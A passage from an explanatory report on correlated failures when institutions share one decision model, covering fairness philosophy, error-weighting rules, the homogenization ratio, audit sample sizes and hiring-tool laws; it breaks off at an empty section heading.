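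The view favours the judges when we apply it to the chance of getting at least one yes. The judges give everyone a 99.9% chance, while the model gives 9,400 people a certain yes and 600 people no chance. Counting the people who get a yes also favours the judges. The view makes more difference if we compare the model with a random process that gives each person a separate 6% risk of failing everywhere. Both exclude 600 people on average, but under the square-root rule the random process is worth about 9,695 units and the model 9,400. By that rule, deciding in advance who will be excluded is as bad as excluding almost 300 more people for certain.

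Stefánsson needs a kind of chance that reflects more than our ignorance but still exists if the laws of physics determine every event. He proposes "Humean" chances, which come from the simplest and most informative rules that fit the facts of the world. On this account, a coin toss has a 50% chance of heads even if the flick of the thumb determines the result. A human judge's mistakes might have chances in this sense. It is less clear that anyone has a chance other than 0 or 1 when a fixed program reads a stored file.

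Stefánsson claims only that the argument holds for survival and similar goods, such as avoiding paralysis, and doubts that it holds for a high income. The argument therefore applies better to diagnosis, and perhaps to decisions about benefits that people need to live on, than to most hiring. Stefánsson also accepts an odd implication of the argument. In an example of Eyal's, German bombers are using a streetlamp to aim at one house during the Blitz. We would have a reason to pay to switch it off even if that would only send the bombs to some other house at random.

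### If identity makes no difference

In 2019 the philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki reviewed the main arguments for favouring identified victims, including ex ante contractualism and the fair distribution of chances, and found none convincing. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, typically agree that it doesn't matter who the victims are or whether anyone can name them. On that view only the total harm counts, so the judges are better only if three refusals are more than about five times as bad as one. If the judges' errors correlated at 0.3, as in the earlier example, the threshold would be about six.

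Above the threshold, the contractualists' reasons and the total harm all favour the judges, so there is little left to argue about. The dispute over identified victims affects the choice mainly when failing everywhere is not much worse than the sum of the separate failures, as with the late fees. When someone loses every source of income, the verdict is the same whether or not they were an identified victim.

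A list still has a practical use, even for people who give identity no moral weight. An institution that knows which 600 refusals are mistaken can correct them before it sends the letters. If it sends them anyway, it can't defend itself by pointing out that the judges would have made more mistakes, because it could have used the model and corrected those 600 refusals.

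## What changes when the victims are a foreseeable subgroup?

An institution may know what sort of people its model will fail without knowing which individuals they will be. In the worked case, the model wrongly refuses 80% of a subgroup of 500 people. What these people can object to depends partly on how the institutions treated them before the switch.

### Who ends up worse off

The judges in the worked case wrongly refuse 10% of everyone. Suppose the institutions can replace them with either the model described so far (the "80% model") or a "9% model" that wrongly refuses 9% of the subgroup and 2% of everyone else.

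| Wrong refusals at each institution | Judges | 80% model | 9% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup (500 people) | 50 | 400 | 45 |
| Everyone else (9,500 people) | 950 | 200 | 190 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 235 |

Both models make fewer mistakes than the judges, and both make mistakes about the subgroup more often than about other people. A fairness test that only compared these two error rates would fail both models. But only the 80% model makes the subgroup worse off than they were under the judges, by multiplying their risk by eight. Under the 9% model, which lowers their risk slightly, they could still object that other people gained more or that the institutions could have found a better model, but they would have no reason to prefer the judges.

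This assumes that only the number of refusals matters. If all three institutions share the 9% model, a member of the subgroup has a 9% chance of three wrong refusals, up from 0.1% with the judges. On the earlier scale, where one refusal is a harm of 1 and two are a harm of 2, the switch helps the subgroup only if three refusals are a harm of less than about 3.3. It helps everyone else as long as three refusals are a harm of less than about 16. If the harm is above about 3.3, sharing the 9% model makes the subgroup worse off, even though each institution's error rate falls. Three different 9% models with independent errors would not have this effect.

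### Levelling down

An institution could easily make the 9% model treat both groups equally by refusing more people outside the subgroup until the model got 9% of them wrong too. That would add 665 wrong refusals at each institution, and if there is no limit on acceptances, it would help nobody. Philosophers call this "levelling down", and many object to any view on which it counts as an improvement.

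Something similar happens in practice, according to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023). Many methods for making models fair require error rates, or some other rates, to be equal across groups, and then keep accuracy as high as they can. The easiest way to meet this requirement is often to make the model worse for the groups it serves well. In cancer screening, this would mean missing more tumours in one group to match the rate in another. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this harms people needlessly, shows too little concern for everyone affected, and wastes a chance to improve the position of disadvantaged groups, which is supposed to be the purpose of fairness research.

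Their alternative is "levelling up", which sets a minimum standard that the model must meet for every group. Suppose a developer could cut the 9% model's error rate for the subgroup to 5%, but only by raising it to 2.1% for everyone else. About 20 members of the subgroup would gain and about 10 other people would lose. This isn't levelling down in their sense, because one group's loss makes the other's gain possible.

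The levelling-down objection therefore counters only the view that the gap between 9% and 2% is bad in itself, not a subgroup member's complaint that the developer could have collected more data about people like them. It also has less force when jobs are limited, since wrongly rejecting more people from one group may then open jobs for another.

### Combining people and models

If an institution helps every group by letting people and models work together, the combination cannot also have a lower average error than both the human and the algorithm alone. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) proves this by sorting cases into types and giving the human and the algorithm an average error, or "loss", for each type. A human who uses the algorithm's advice achieves "complementarity" if the average loss is lower than that of either the unaided human or the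 algorithm, and "fairness of benefit" if the loss is lower than the unaided human's for every type of case.

The proof assumes that the combined loss for each type depends only on the human's and the algorithm's losses for that type, and that it always lies between them. If the combined loss is lower than the unaided human's for every type, the algorithm's loss must also be lower than the human's for every type. The combined loss then can't be lower than the algorithm's for any type, so its average can't be lower either.

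In one of the paper's examples, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and the loss is how many grades off they are. There are two equally common types of patient.

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor using the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The combination has the lowest average loss and treats the two types almost equally, but it leaves type 2 patients worse off than the doctor alone did. The 9% model lowers the error rate for both groups, even though it treats them unequally. Equality between groups is therefore a poor guide to whether a system has made anyone worse off.

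Donahue and colleagues prove that under complementarity at least one type doesn't gain, which is weaker than their claim that at least one group does worse than before. A doctor who always knew when to trust the algorithm would keep type 2 patients at 0.35, as before, and lower the average to 0.275. Similarly, the institutions in the worked case could send the subgroup to the judges and everyone else to the 80% model. Each institution would then make 250 mistakes, compared with 600 for the model alone and 1,000 for the judges alone, and neither group would be worse off than before.

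The assumption that the combined loss lies between the other two may also be wrong. A doctor learns things from talking to a patient that an algorithm may never receive as data, and using both might correct mistakes that each makes on the same type of case. Every type could then gain. This seems more likely the broader the type is, because a group such as women includes some cases the doctor judges better and others where the algorithm is more accurate.

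### Three tools for bail

Choosing between imperfect systems can involve more than accuracy and equality. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) imagine a court system choosing a tool to predict which defendants would endanger the public if released before trial.

- Option A is fairly accurate overall but more likely to overstate the risk for Black and male defendants.
- Option B has no such bias, but its error rate is slightly higher for every demographic group.
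- Option C is as accurate as A and as neutral as B, but it needs more sensitive personal data.

Choosing Option B over Option A would be levelling down if B made more harmful mistakes than A about every group, including Black defendants. But B could make more mistakes about Black defendants in total and still wrongly jail fewer of them, because overstating a defendant's risk can keep them in jail, while understating it helps them. Option C avoids the problem by making everyone give up some privacy.

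To find out who would be worse off, the court also needs to know how its judges assess risk without a tool. If they overstate the risk for Black defendants more than A does, even A may leave those defendants better off. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that critics often compare a model with a perfect system instead of with the people it would replace. They conclude that unless the law sets priorities, almost any conscientious choice between competing kinds of fairness is "fair enough".

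They make an exception for needless faults. They consider criticism valid if a fault is known or reasonably discoverable and the developer can correct it without making the system much less fair in other ways. One of their examples is a healthcare tool that used patients' past medical costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had often gone without treatment for financial and other reasons, so the tool rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients. A better measure of health could have reduced this bias with little or no loss of other kinds of fairness.

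This standard may be too lenient on the 80% model if the developer can't fix it. A fault in how an institution uses a model is separate from a fault in the model itself, and the institutions could still send the subgroup's cases to the judges.

### Every mistake belongs to some group

So far, we have taken for granted which groups to compare. But any imperfect model fails at least one group, the people it gets wrong.

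In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) uses this point against a popular test of fairness. A risk score is "calibrated" within a group if, for example, 30% of the members who score 30% have the predicted outcome. Philosophers and lawyers often say that a score calibrated within each race means the same thing for people of every race. Hu replies that each person belongs to many groups, and that only a perfect model is calibrated within all of them.

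This is a version of the reference class problem, which goes back to the philosophers John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. A person belongs to several classes with different rates of some outcome, and the statistics don't determine which rate applies to that person. In the worked case, the same person might have a 6% risk as an applicant, an 80% risk as a member of the subgroup and a 1% risk as a graduate of a certain college. Choosing the wrong class can itself be an injustice. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of a woman at a club who inferred the role of someone named Franklin from the race of the club's attendants, when clothing would have been a better guide.

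An institution can decide whether a group's failure rate gives it a reason to act without finding each member's one true risk. The problem would be serious if the group's complaint depended on finding that risk. Four properties seem relevant to the institution's decision.

A subgroup is foreseeable only if we can identify its members without already knowing the right answers. "Applicants with facial differences" meets this condition, but "the people whom the model wrongly refuses" doesn't, because we would have to know which refusals were wrong.

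The failure rate must also hold for new cases. Suppose a model errs on 6% of people at random, and an auditor examines 1,000 unrelated groups of 20 people. About six of the groups will have an error rate of 25% or more by chance. The auditor can rule out most of these by retesting them on fresh data.

The third property, social salience, gives a group's failures extra weight but isn't essential. Race, sex and disability matter because mistakes about these groups can add to existing disadvantages and stigma. But Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, warns that focusing on familiar groups hides other harms. Investigators found that digitally adding glasses or a bookshelf to a candidate's video raised the score given by one video interview tool. People without bookshelves aren't a recognized social group, yet an employer can predict that such a tool will undervalue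 them. Narayanan adds that companies mostly use tools like this to hire for lower-paid work in shops and call centres, and a fairness test of a single system can't detect that pattern.

Finally, it matters whether the institution can recognize members of the subgroup when they apply and send them to a judge or another model that makes fewer errors on their cases. If the judges also wrongly refused 80% of the subgroup, sending people to them wouldn't help, though the institution would still have reason to warn people or improve the model.

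The subgroup of 500 has all of these properties except perhaps salience, since we haven't said what the trait is. The 80% model wrongly refuses 200 people outside the subgroup, who lack even the first property. Being wrongly refused may be just as bad for them, but the institution couldn't have singled them out for protection.

### One person, two descriptions

Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person, which complicates the claim that a policy improves everyone's prospects. Mahtani's later paper, *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, illustrates this with a doctor who has one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. The doctor hears that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones is running late, but doesn't know which of them is Alice. A full dose is worth 10 to a patient, half a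 dose 4 and no dose 0.

| | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat whoever comes first | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Treating the first arrival is better for both Alice and Belinda, so it seems nobody could object. But it is worse for Ms Jones, who is either Alice or Belinda.

The switch to the 80% model works the same way. Applicants can expect fewer wrong refusals if we describe them by name alone, but members of the subgroup can expect more if we describe them as members. Even the 9% model makes somebody worse off under some description, such as "the alphabetically first person whom the model will wrongly refuse".

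*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that there is no good reason to exclude that description as contrived, since we could give this person a name and collect a thick file on them without knowing who they were. We also can't simply choose the most relevant descriptions, because that is a moral choice, and the principle was supposed to need only concern for each person's prospects. If a policy counts as better for everyone whenever it is better under at least one set of descriptions, the principle amounts in nearly all cases to comparing totals. If the policy must be better under every set, the principle will approve far fewer policies. Other philosophers think they can solve the puzzle and save the principle.

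Because of this puzzle, an institution's claim that "everyone's risk went down" is incomplete. In *Names that contain multitudes*, Mahtani (2024) suggests that policymakers ask how else they could describe the people affected and whether that would change the decision. The four properties above are one way to choose descriptions. Using them involves a moral choice, because they favour descriptions that somebody can use to prevent harm.

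### What an institution should do

An institution can foresee that a model will harm someone without foreseeing what kind of person it will harm. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) calls a harm foreseeable if it is almost certain to happen to at least one person. By that definition, even the judges' triple refusals are foreseeable, since they will almost certainly fail somebody. Knowing the subgroup is more useful, because an institution can protect 500 people much more cheaply than 10,000.

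This is a reason to test the model on different kinds of people before using it. If the test reveals the 80% error rate, sending the subgroup's cases to human judges would take only a twentieth of the judges' former work and prevent 350 mistakes at each institution. Endörfer quotes a principle from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai that people may reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would bring a similar benefit. The subgroup could use this principle to reject being judged by the model alone, since everyone else would keep all the model's benefits if human judges handled the subgroup's cases.

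Warning the subgroup is easier than fixing the model but often helps less. A job applicant who knows that a model makes more errors about people like them can look for an employer that doesn't use it. Someone claiming a state benefit has nowhere else to go, so a warning helps them only if they can also appeal. Narayanan describes how governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often on flawed data and without a chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021.

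### Paying for the harm

An institution might instead keep the model and compensate its victims. Endörfer discusses an Amish farmer called Jeb, who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people like him each have a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, and Jeb loses an arm. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate him. Airlines could pay that sum to anyone they injure, or pay 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk and nothing afterwards.

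The two schemes have the same expected value for each person beforehand, so ex ante contractualists, who discount complaints by the odds of harm, can't explain why it would be wrong to give Jeb 50 cents and nothing more. Endörfer calls this the "callousness objection". Ex ante contractualists could reply that we have a separate duty to help injured people. But if that duty were as generous as full compensation, the rival ex post view could allow air travel too, and would no longer look too strict. If the duty covered only emergency care, Jeb would remain much worse off than necessary. They could also reply that people fear risk and would prefer insurance, but a slightly larger payment in advance could make up for that.

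The objection is weaker for victims in the subgroup than for other victims. Suppose three wrong refusals cost a person $20,000. An advance payment that matched each person's risk would give every member of the subgroup $16,000, so the 400 victims among them would each be $4,000 short. Everyone else would receive about $421, so the 200 victims among them would each be more than $19,500 short. When a trait predicts failure better, risk-based payments to everyone who has it cover more of each victim's loss.

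To compensate people afterwards, the institution must find out which refusals were wrong. A benefits office that finds out in time can pay the benefit, plus something for the delay, but an employer may never find out.

Compensation also can't justify everything. As Endörfer notes, we may not fire a loaded revolver at people's legs even if we pay for any injuries. Contractualists hold that people can reject some kinds of conduct for what they are, including stigmatizing or discriminating against people. If the subgroup is defined by race or disability, its members could therefore reject a policy of misjudging them and compensating them for it. And no payment can make up for a death, so offering to compensate the patients who die can't justify a hospital's use of a model that foreseeably misses one group's tumours.

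### Carrying on after finding out

Suppose an institution starts using the 80% model in good faith and discovers the subgroup's error rate a year later. Is it worse to continue than it was to start?

The harm is the same in both years. Steuwer, who discounts complaints for real chance but not for ignorance, would say that the victims' complaints are equally strong too. But in the first year the institution had the excuse that it didn't know about the problem. In the second year it knows, and each refusal is a new decision, so it seems more to blame for continuing.

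Continuing to use a model after learning that it fails a subgroup is worse than starting to use it without knowing, but how much worse depends on why the institution didn't know. If a cheap test would have revealed the problem, starting without that test was nearly as bad as continuing, because otherwise institutions could avoid blame by not testing.

Continuing to use the model unchanged is hard to defend when the institution can send the subgroup to the judges. If it can't, perhaps because it has no way to recognize members of the subgroup, it must choose between the model and the judges for everyone. At each institution, going back to the judges would prevent 350 wrong refusals in the subgroup but cause 750 more among other people. The model is therefore better if we compare the total number of mistakes. A contractualist who compares individual complaints would favour the judges, because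 the model raises each subgroup member's risk by 70 percentage points and lowers anyone else's by only about eight.

This conflict wouldn't arise with separate 9% models. Finding the gap between 9% and 2% would be a reason to look for a better model, but going back to the judges would lead to more mistakes about both groups.

Some institutions act when they find such a problem. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, and British police changed a tool for predicting reoffending because of concern that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan doubts changes like these would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it.

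## How should an evaluation weigh correlated failures?

An institution that checks only its model's average error rate will not learn that the model wrongly refuses 80% of a subgroup, or that the same 600 people are refused everywhere. There are several reasonable ways to count errors, and the model does better than the judges on some and worse on others.

### Scoring the worked case

The table applies five rules to the worked case. It also includes three independent models that err on 6% of people, assuming their errors fall evenly across the population. Lower values are better in every row.

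| Rule | Human judges | One shared model | Three independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| People with at least one failure | 2,710 | 600 | 1,694 |
| Error rate in the worst-served group | 10% | 80% | 6% |
| People who fail everywhere | 10 | 600 | 2 |
| Sum of squared failures | 3,600 | 5,400 | 2,016 |

The last rule assigns a loss of n² to a person with n failures. The judges' total loss is 2,430 × 1 + 270 × 4 + 10 × 9 = 3,600, and the shared model's is 600 × 9 = 5,400. The shared model does better than the judges under the first two rules and worse under the other three.

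Each rule rests on a moral judgment. Using the average error rate means counting every wrong refusal as equally bad, regardless of who suffers it or how many they have already had. This is appropriate for the late fees in the earlier example, where three charges cost three times as much as one.

Counting people with at least one failure implies that only a person's first failure harms them. That might be roughly right for false accusations of fraud, if one is enough to ruin a person's reputation. This count is the only rule here under which one shared model scores better than three independent ones, because more people have no errors when the errors fall on the same people.

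The worst-group rule gives absolute priority to the group with the highest error rate, however small the group and however much it harms others. An evaluator following the rule would choose the judges even over a model that wrongly refused 11% of the subgroup and nobody else, although that model would make 55 mistakes at each institution and the judges would make 1,000. The result also depends on which groups the evaluator thought to list.

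Counting only the people whom every institution rejects assumes that one acceptance is enough, as it is for someone who needs a single job. But if every applicant were wrongly refused by exactly two of the three institutions, this rule would give the system a perfect score.

Squaring the failures makes each one worse than the last, since the first adds 1 to a person's loss, the second 3 and the third 5. The square is arbitrary, so it helps to try other powers. If n failures count as nᵃ, the total loss is 2,430 + 270 × 2ᵃ + 10 × 3ᵃ under the judges and 600 × 3ᵃ under the model. The totals are equal when a is about 1.54, which makes three failures about 5.4 times as bad as one. The earlier threshold of about 5 was lower because it counted two failures as only twice as bad as one. If people applied to ten institutions instead of three, the judges would cause less total loss whenever a was above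 about 1.3. An evaluator therefore has to know how many institutions people usually apply to as well as how much repeated failure hurts them.

### Why the homogenization ratio can't stand alone

Bommasani and colleagues designed their ratio to be separate from accuracy. In their experiments with adapted foundation models, the ratio was mostly unrelated or only weakly related to accuracy. They note that this separation isn't guaranteed in theory, and it doesn't hold when the deciders are identical.

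If *k* deciders share a model with error rate *p*, a share *p* of people fail everywhere, while the expected share is pᵏ. The ratio is therefore

H = p / pᵏ = p^(1−k)

With three deciders this is 1/p², which rises as the model improves.

| Shared model's error rate | People who fail everywhere, of 10,000 | H |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4 |
| 6% | 600 | 278 |
| 3% | 300 | 1,111 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |

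If three judges each decided by tossing a coin, their ratio would be 1, like that of any independent deciders, but 1,250 people would still fail with all three.

A vendor could also lower the ratio by making its product worse. Suppose each institution in the worked case randomly refuses a tenth of the people the shared model would accept. Its error rate rises to 15.4%, total failures rise from 1,800 to 4,620, and the number of people who fail everywhere rises from 600 to about 609. But H falls from 278 to about 17, because the expected number of systemic failures grows much faster than the actual number. Bommasani and colleagues warn that optimizing their measure directly may not lead to good outcomes and could contribute to "ethics-washing".

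Subtracting the expected number of people who fail everywhere from the observed number works better here. The excess is about 598 people for the 6% model, 300 for the 3% model and 100 for the 1% model. But it is zero for the coin-tossing judges, so an evaluation also needs to report the observed number.

A correlation coefficient has a different fault. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give the highest possible correlation between two yes-or-no events with probabilities p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is the larger:

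√(p₂(1 − p₁)) / √(p₁(1 − p₂))

If one institution errs on 20% of people and another on 2%, the correlation between their errors can't exceed 0.29, even if the first fails everyone the second fails. A reader who saw 0.29 would probably think the overlap was modest.

### Unequal outcomes and shared disasters

Economists have long asked how to compare policies that do the same expected harm but distribute the risk differently. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, argued that a fair chance can make one policy better than another. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, illustrates the argument with a prize that we can either give to Ann or award to Ann or Bob by tossing a coin. Diamond would toss the coin because it gives both of them a fair chance. A utilitarian, who adds up well-being, would have no preference,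 because either way one person ends up with a prize worth 4 and the other with nothing.

A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 shows why it is hard to add a concern for equality to the utilitarian sum. It assumes that the value of a risky policy is the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes, and that a policy that improves everyone's expected well-being is always better. Any method that meets both conditions must rank policies by a weighted sum of people's well-being, so someone who also cares about equality has to relax one of the conditions.

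Some egalitarians relax the first condition and compare only people's prospects. Fleurbaey objects with an example in which climate change will either help cold regions and hurt hot ones or do the reverse. Well-being will be much worse distributed either way. If nobody knows which will happen, everyone's expected well-being may be unchanged. On this view, the change is then harmless, even though the result is certain to be bad.

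Fleurbaey's method finds, for each possible outcome, the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages these levels over the outcomes. One way to find the level is to average the square roots of people's well-being and square the result. Suppose a coin toss decides which of Ann and Bob gets 4 and which gets 0. The level is 1 whoever wins, so the average is 1. If the coin instead gave both of them 4 or both of them 0, the levels would be 4 and 0, with an average of 2. Ann and Bob each have the same chances in both cases, but Fleurbaey's method ranks the second case higher because neither ends up worse off than the other.

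People who want to avoid catastrophes have the opposite preference. Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) showed that this aim conflicts with sharing risks equally. Suppose one person is certain to die and another is safe. If each instead faces an independent 50% risk, their risks are equal and the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is now a 25% chance that both will die.

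Bernard and colleagues point out that Keeney assumed the risks were independent. If a coin flip decides which of the two people dies, each has a 50% risk and exactly one dies, so the risk is equal and the outcome is no more catastrophic. They also prove that, if two people's individual risks are fixed, a higher correlation between their deaths always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic.

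Fleurbaey suspects that catastrophe aversion is attractive only when we imagine that a disaster for one generation would endanger the next. Surveys of people's preferences conflict. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, an early reply to Keeney, reports that when respondents compared one certain death with small independent risks for everyone, most showed catastrophe aversion rather than a preference for equity. But *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a review of later research by Rheinberger and Treich, finds more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

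*Evaluating risky prospects* (Bovens, 2014) separates four concerns that an evaluator might have, using contaminated food as the main example. The same method can compare three systems in which an average of 600 out of 10,000 people are rejected everywhere they apply. In the first, the shared model always rejects the same 600 people. In the second, each person has a separate 6% risk of being rejected everywhere. In the third, a shared model has a 6% chance of receiving a corrupted update that makes it reject everybody.

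If getting a yes is worth 1 and not getting one is worth 0, all three systems have an average value of 0.94. To account for a concern, Bovens averages the square roots of the values, either across people or across possible outcomes depending on the concern, and squares the result. If a system has the feature the evaluator dislikes, its score falls to 0.94², or about 0.88.

| What the evaluator dislikes | Same 600 people | Separate risks | Corrupted update |
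|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal outcomes | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Catastrophes | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Unequal prospects | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Risk to individuals | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes prefers the corrupted update, because everyone has the same outcome. Someone who dislikes catastrophes likes it least. Bovens thinks the right priority depends on what people stand to lose. Avoiding a catastrophe may matter more when lives are at risk, and equality may matter more when the harm is a medical bill that leaves some people far poorer than others.

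The last row may seem perverse, since the shared model removes the risk to individuals only by making some of them certain to fail. Bovens defends the concern with an example about admissions. Suppose three people apply for two places. A reliable test always turns away the weakest applicant, while an unreliable one might turn away any of them. The reliable test is better, even though it puts all the "risk" on one person. Concentrated refusals are therefore a warning sign only insofar as they are mistakes, and evaluators should count mistakes separately from refusals wherever they can.

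The sum of squared failures is 5,400 for all three systems because it measures how failures accumulate for each person, not how many people they affect at once. An evaluator who worries about disasters needs a separate measure of them.

Fleurbaey's method has its own drawback. Suppose Ann swaps a guaranteed well-being of 2 for a coin toss between 4 and 0, while Bob keeps a guaranteed 2. The score drops from 2 to about 1.71, although Ann's expected well-being is unchanged and Bob is unaffected. An evaluator using this method can't assess one group's risks without knowing how well off everyone else is. Fleurbaey notes that even the well-being of people who have already died could affect the result.

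### The humans actually replaced

The first table assumed that the judges' errors were independent, but real judges often share mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the judges' sum of squared failures is

3,600 + 5,400ρ

The shared model's total is 5,400, so the judges do better only if ρ is below one third. At a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, the judges' total is 5,220 and the two systems are almost tied. An institution that assumes its judges are independent could reach the wrong conclusion about its own model.

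To estimate how correlated the errors are, an institution could have several judges decide the same sample of files before switching to the model, without seeing each other's decisions, and run the model on the same files. It also needs to know the right answers, because judges who agree may all be right.

When nobody can know whether the people who were turned away should have been accepted, economists use an "outcome test", which compares how well accepted people from different groups perform. If accepted members of one group do better, the institution may have held that group to a higher standard. *Decision System Engineering* simulates a population in which a typical candidate has a 5% chance of success and an evaluator accepts the top tenth, but marks one group up and another down. Accepted members of the disfavoured group have a 34% chance of success on average, compared with 18% for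 the favoured group. But a gap can also arise without bias if the groups differ in average quality, and the test can't identify which refusals were wrong.

The comparison should also cover the whole decision process after the switch to a model, since people often decide whether to follow its recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues cite one study in which people who saw algorithmic recommendations made more discriminatory decisions than people who judged alone, and others in which following the recommendations led to better hires.

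### Following people from one decider to the next

To count the people who fail everywhere, an evaluator needs to link each person's results. In their hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues compared how often applicants received each number of recommendations, including none, with how often they would if the decisions were independent. The table extends the earlier example of three positions that reject 30%, 40% and 50% of applicants.

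| Recommendations | Expected share of applicants |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| One | 29% |
| Two | 44% |
| Three | 21% |

If more people than expected receive no recommendations and more than expected receive all three, the same people are being favoured or rejected across positions. Publishing the whole distribution also shows readers how many people received only one recommendation and so came close to being rejected for every position.

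Data on whether several companies reject the same applicant is hard to get. The US government collects yearly demographic figures on large employers' staff, but these are anonymous totals that don't track individual applicants across companies. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, which often cover the same applicant many times. If privacy rules prevent this, agencies could look for longer job searches in workforce surveys. A vendor's market share is a poor substitute for this data, because one vendor's models can differ from each other and rival vendors' models can reject the same people.

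### One position at a time

The combined figures for all pymetrics positions hid large gaps at some of them, and combined figures for similar jobs can hide gaps too. In computing and mathematical jobs, the pymetrics models' impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold, yet the models had an adverse impact on Black applicants at one in six of the positions tested. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group in which the combined ratio for Black or Asian applicants fell below 0.8.

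An evaluator should test each position separately but also publish the combined results, because a small gap that recurs at every position may be visible only in the total.

### Groups that nobody has named

A model may fail a group that no auditor thought to check. Suppose each application records 20 yes-or-no answers. There are 40 possible groups of applicants who share one answer, 760 who share two and 9,120 who share three, or 9,920 groups in all. Even if the model treated all these groups alike, testing each one with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 496 of them.

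An auditor can avoid most false alarms by randomly splitting the files in half. A program searches the first half for facts that predict the model's mistakes, and the auditor then tests only the most suspicious groups on the second half. If the search produces five groups, a cut-off of 1% for each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. Testing all 9,920 groups with the same protection would require a cut-off of about 0.0005%, which a small group could rarely meet.

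This search can't find a group whose shared trait, such as an accent or a facial difference, isn't recorded in the files. An auditor could look for such traits by interviewing people who failed everywhere. If those people share no recognizable trait, like the 200 outside the subgroup in the worked case, only individual results will reveal the problem.

### How many people to test

Suppose human judges wrongly refuse 10% of everyone, and an auditor wants to know whether a model does worse for a subgroup that makes up 1% of applicants. If p₀ is the judges' error rate and p₁ is the model's true error rate for the subgroup, the auditor needs roughly this many members:

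n = ((1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

The 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real problem. The formula gives slightly low answers for small samples, so the table corrects for this.

| Model's error rate for the subgroup | Members needed | Random applicants needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 300 |
| 30% | 25 | 2,500 |
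| 20% | about 80 | 8,000 |
| 15% | about 270 | 27,000 |

An error rate of 80% is so high that two mistakes about three people would be good evidence of a problem. But a random sample of 300 applicants could easily include fewer than three members of a 1% subgroup, and the auditor would need about 630 applicants to be 95% sure of getting three. Lower error rates are much harder to detect. The average pymetrics position had 2,404 applications, of which about 24 would come from a 1% subgroup. That is almost enough to detect an error rate of 30%, but far too few to detect 20%.

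If the auditor can recognize members of the subgroup, recruiting them directly takes much less work than testing thousands of random applicants. Checking many groups at once requires more members of each. With 100 groups, an auditor needs about 185 members of each, instead of 80, to detect an error rate of 20% with the same overall protection against false alarms. These figures also assume that the auditor knows the right answer for every member tested.

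Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence of safety. If a model makes no mistakes about 30 members of a group, its true error rate for the group could still be as high as 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

### What the law requires

Current law mostly deals with discrimination against particular groups by one employer or one system. In the United States, the four-fifths rule comes from enforcement of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII can make an employer liable for a practice with a disparate impact even if nobody intended to discriminate. In 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order didn't repeal Title VII, and applicants can still sue. Bommasani and colleagues (2026) thought it was unclear how the order would affect employment policy.

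New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to have their automated hiring tools independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. The audit must report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio. The city's rules let the auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an audit could comply without calculating one for a 1% subgroup.

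The city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from many employers, and Bommasani and colleagues say its worked example appears to combine all of that data. An audit that followed the example could miss the gaps the researchers found at individual positions. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers have discretion over whether it applies to them.

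The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that recruit or select workers as high-risk, so the companies that provide or use them have compliance duties. These were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

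None of these laws requires anyone to count the people several employers reject. Discrimination agencies can investigate only discrimination based on traits the law protects, such as race, sex and age, so they may have no power to help people rejected everywhere for some other reason. Independent researchers could fill part of the gap if they had the data. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider requiring hiring vendors to provide it, as the EU already requires of online platforms with at least 45 million users.

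### A minimum set of figures

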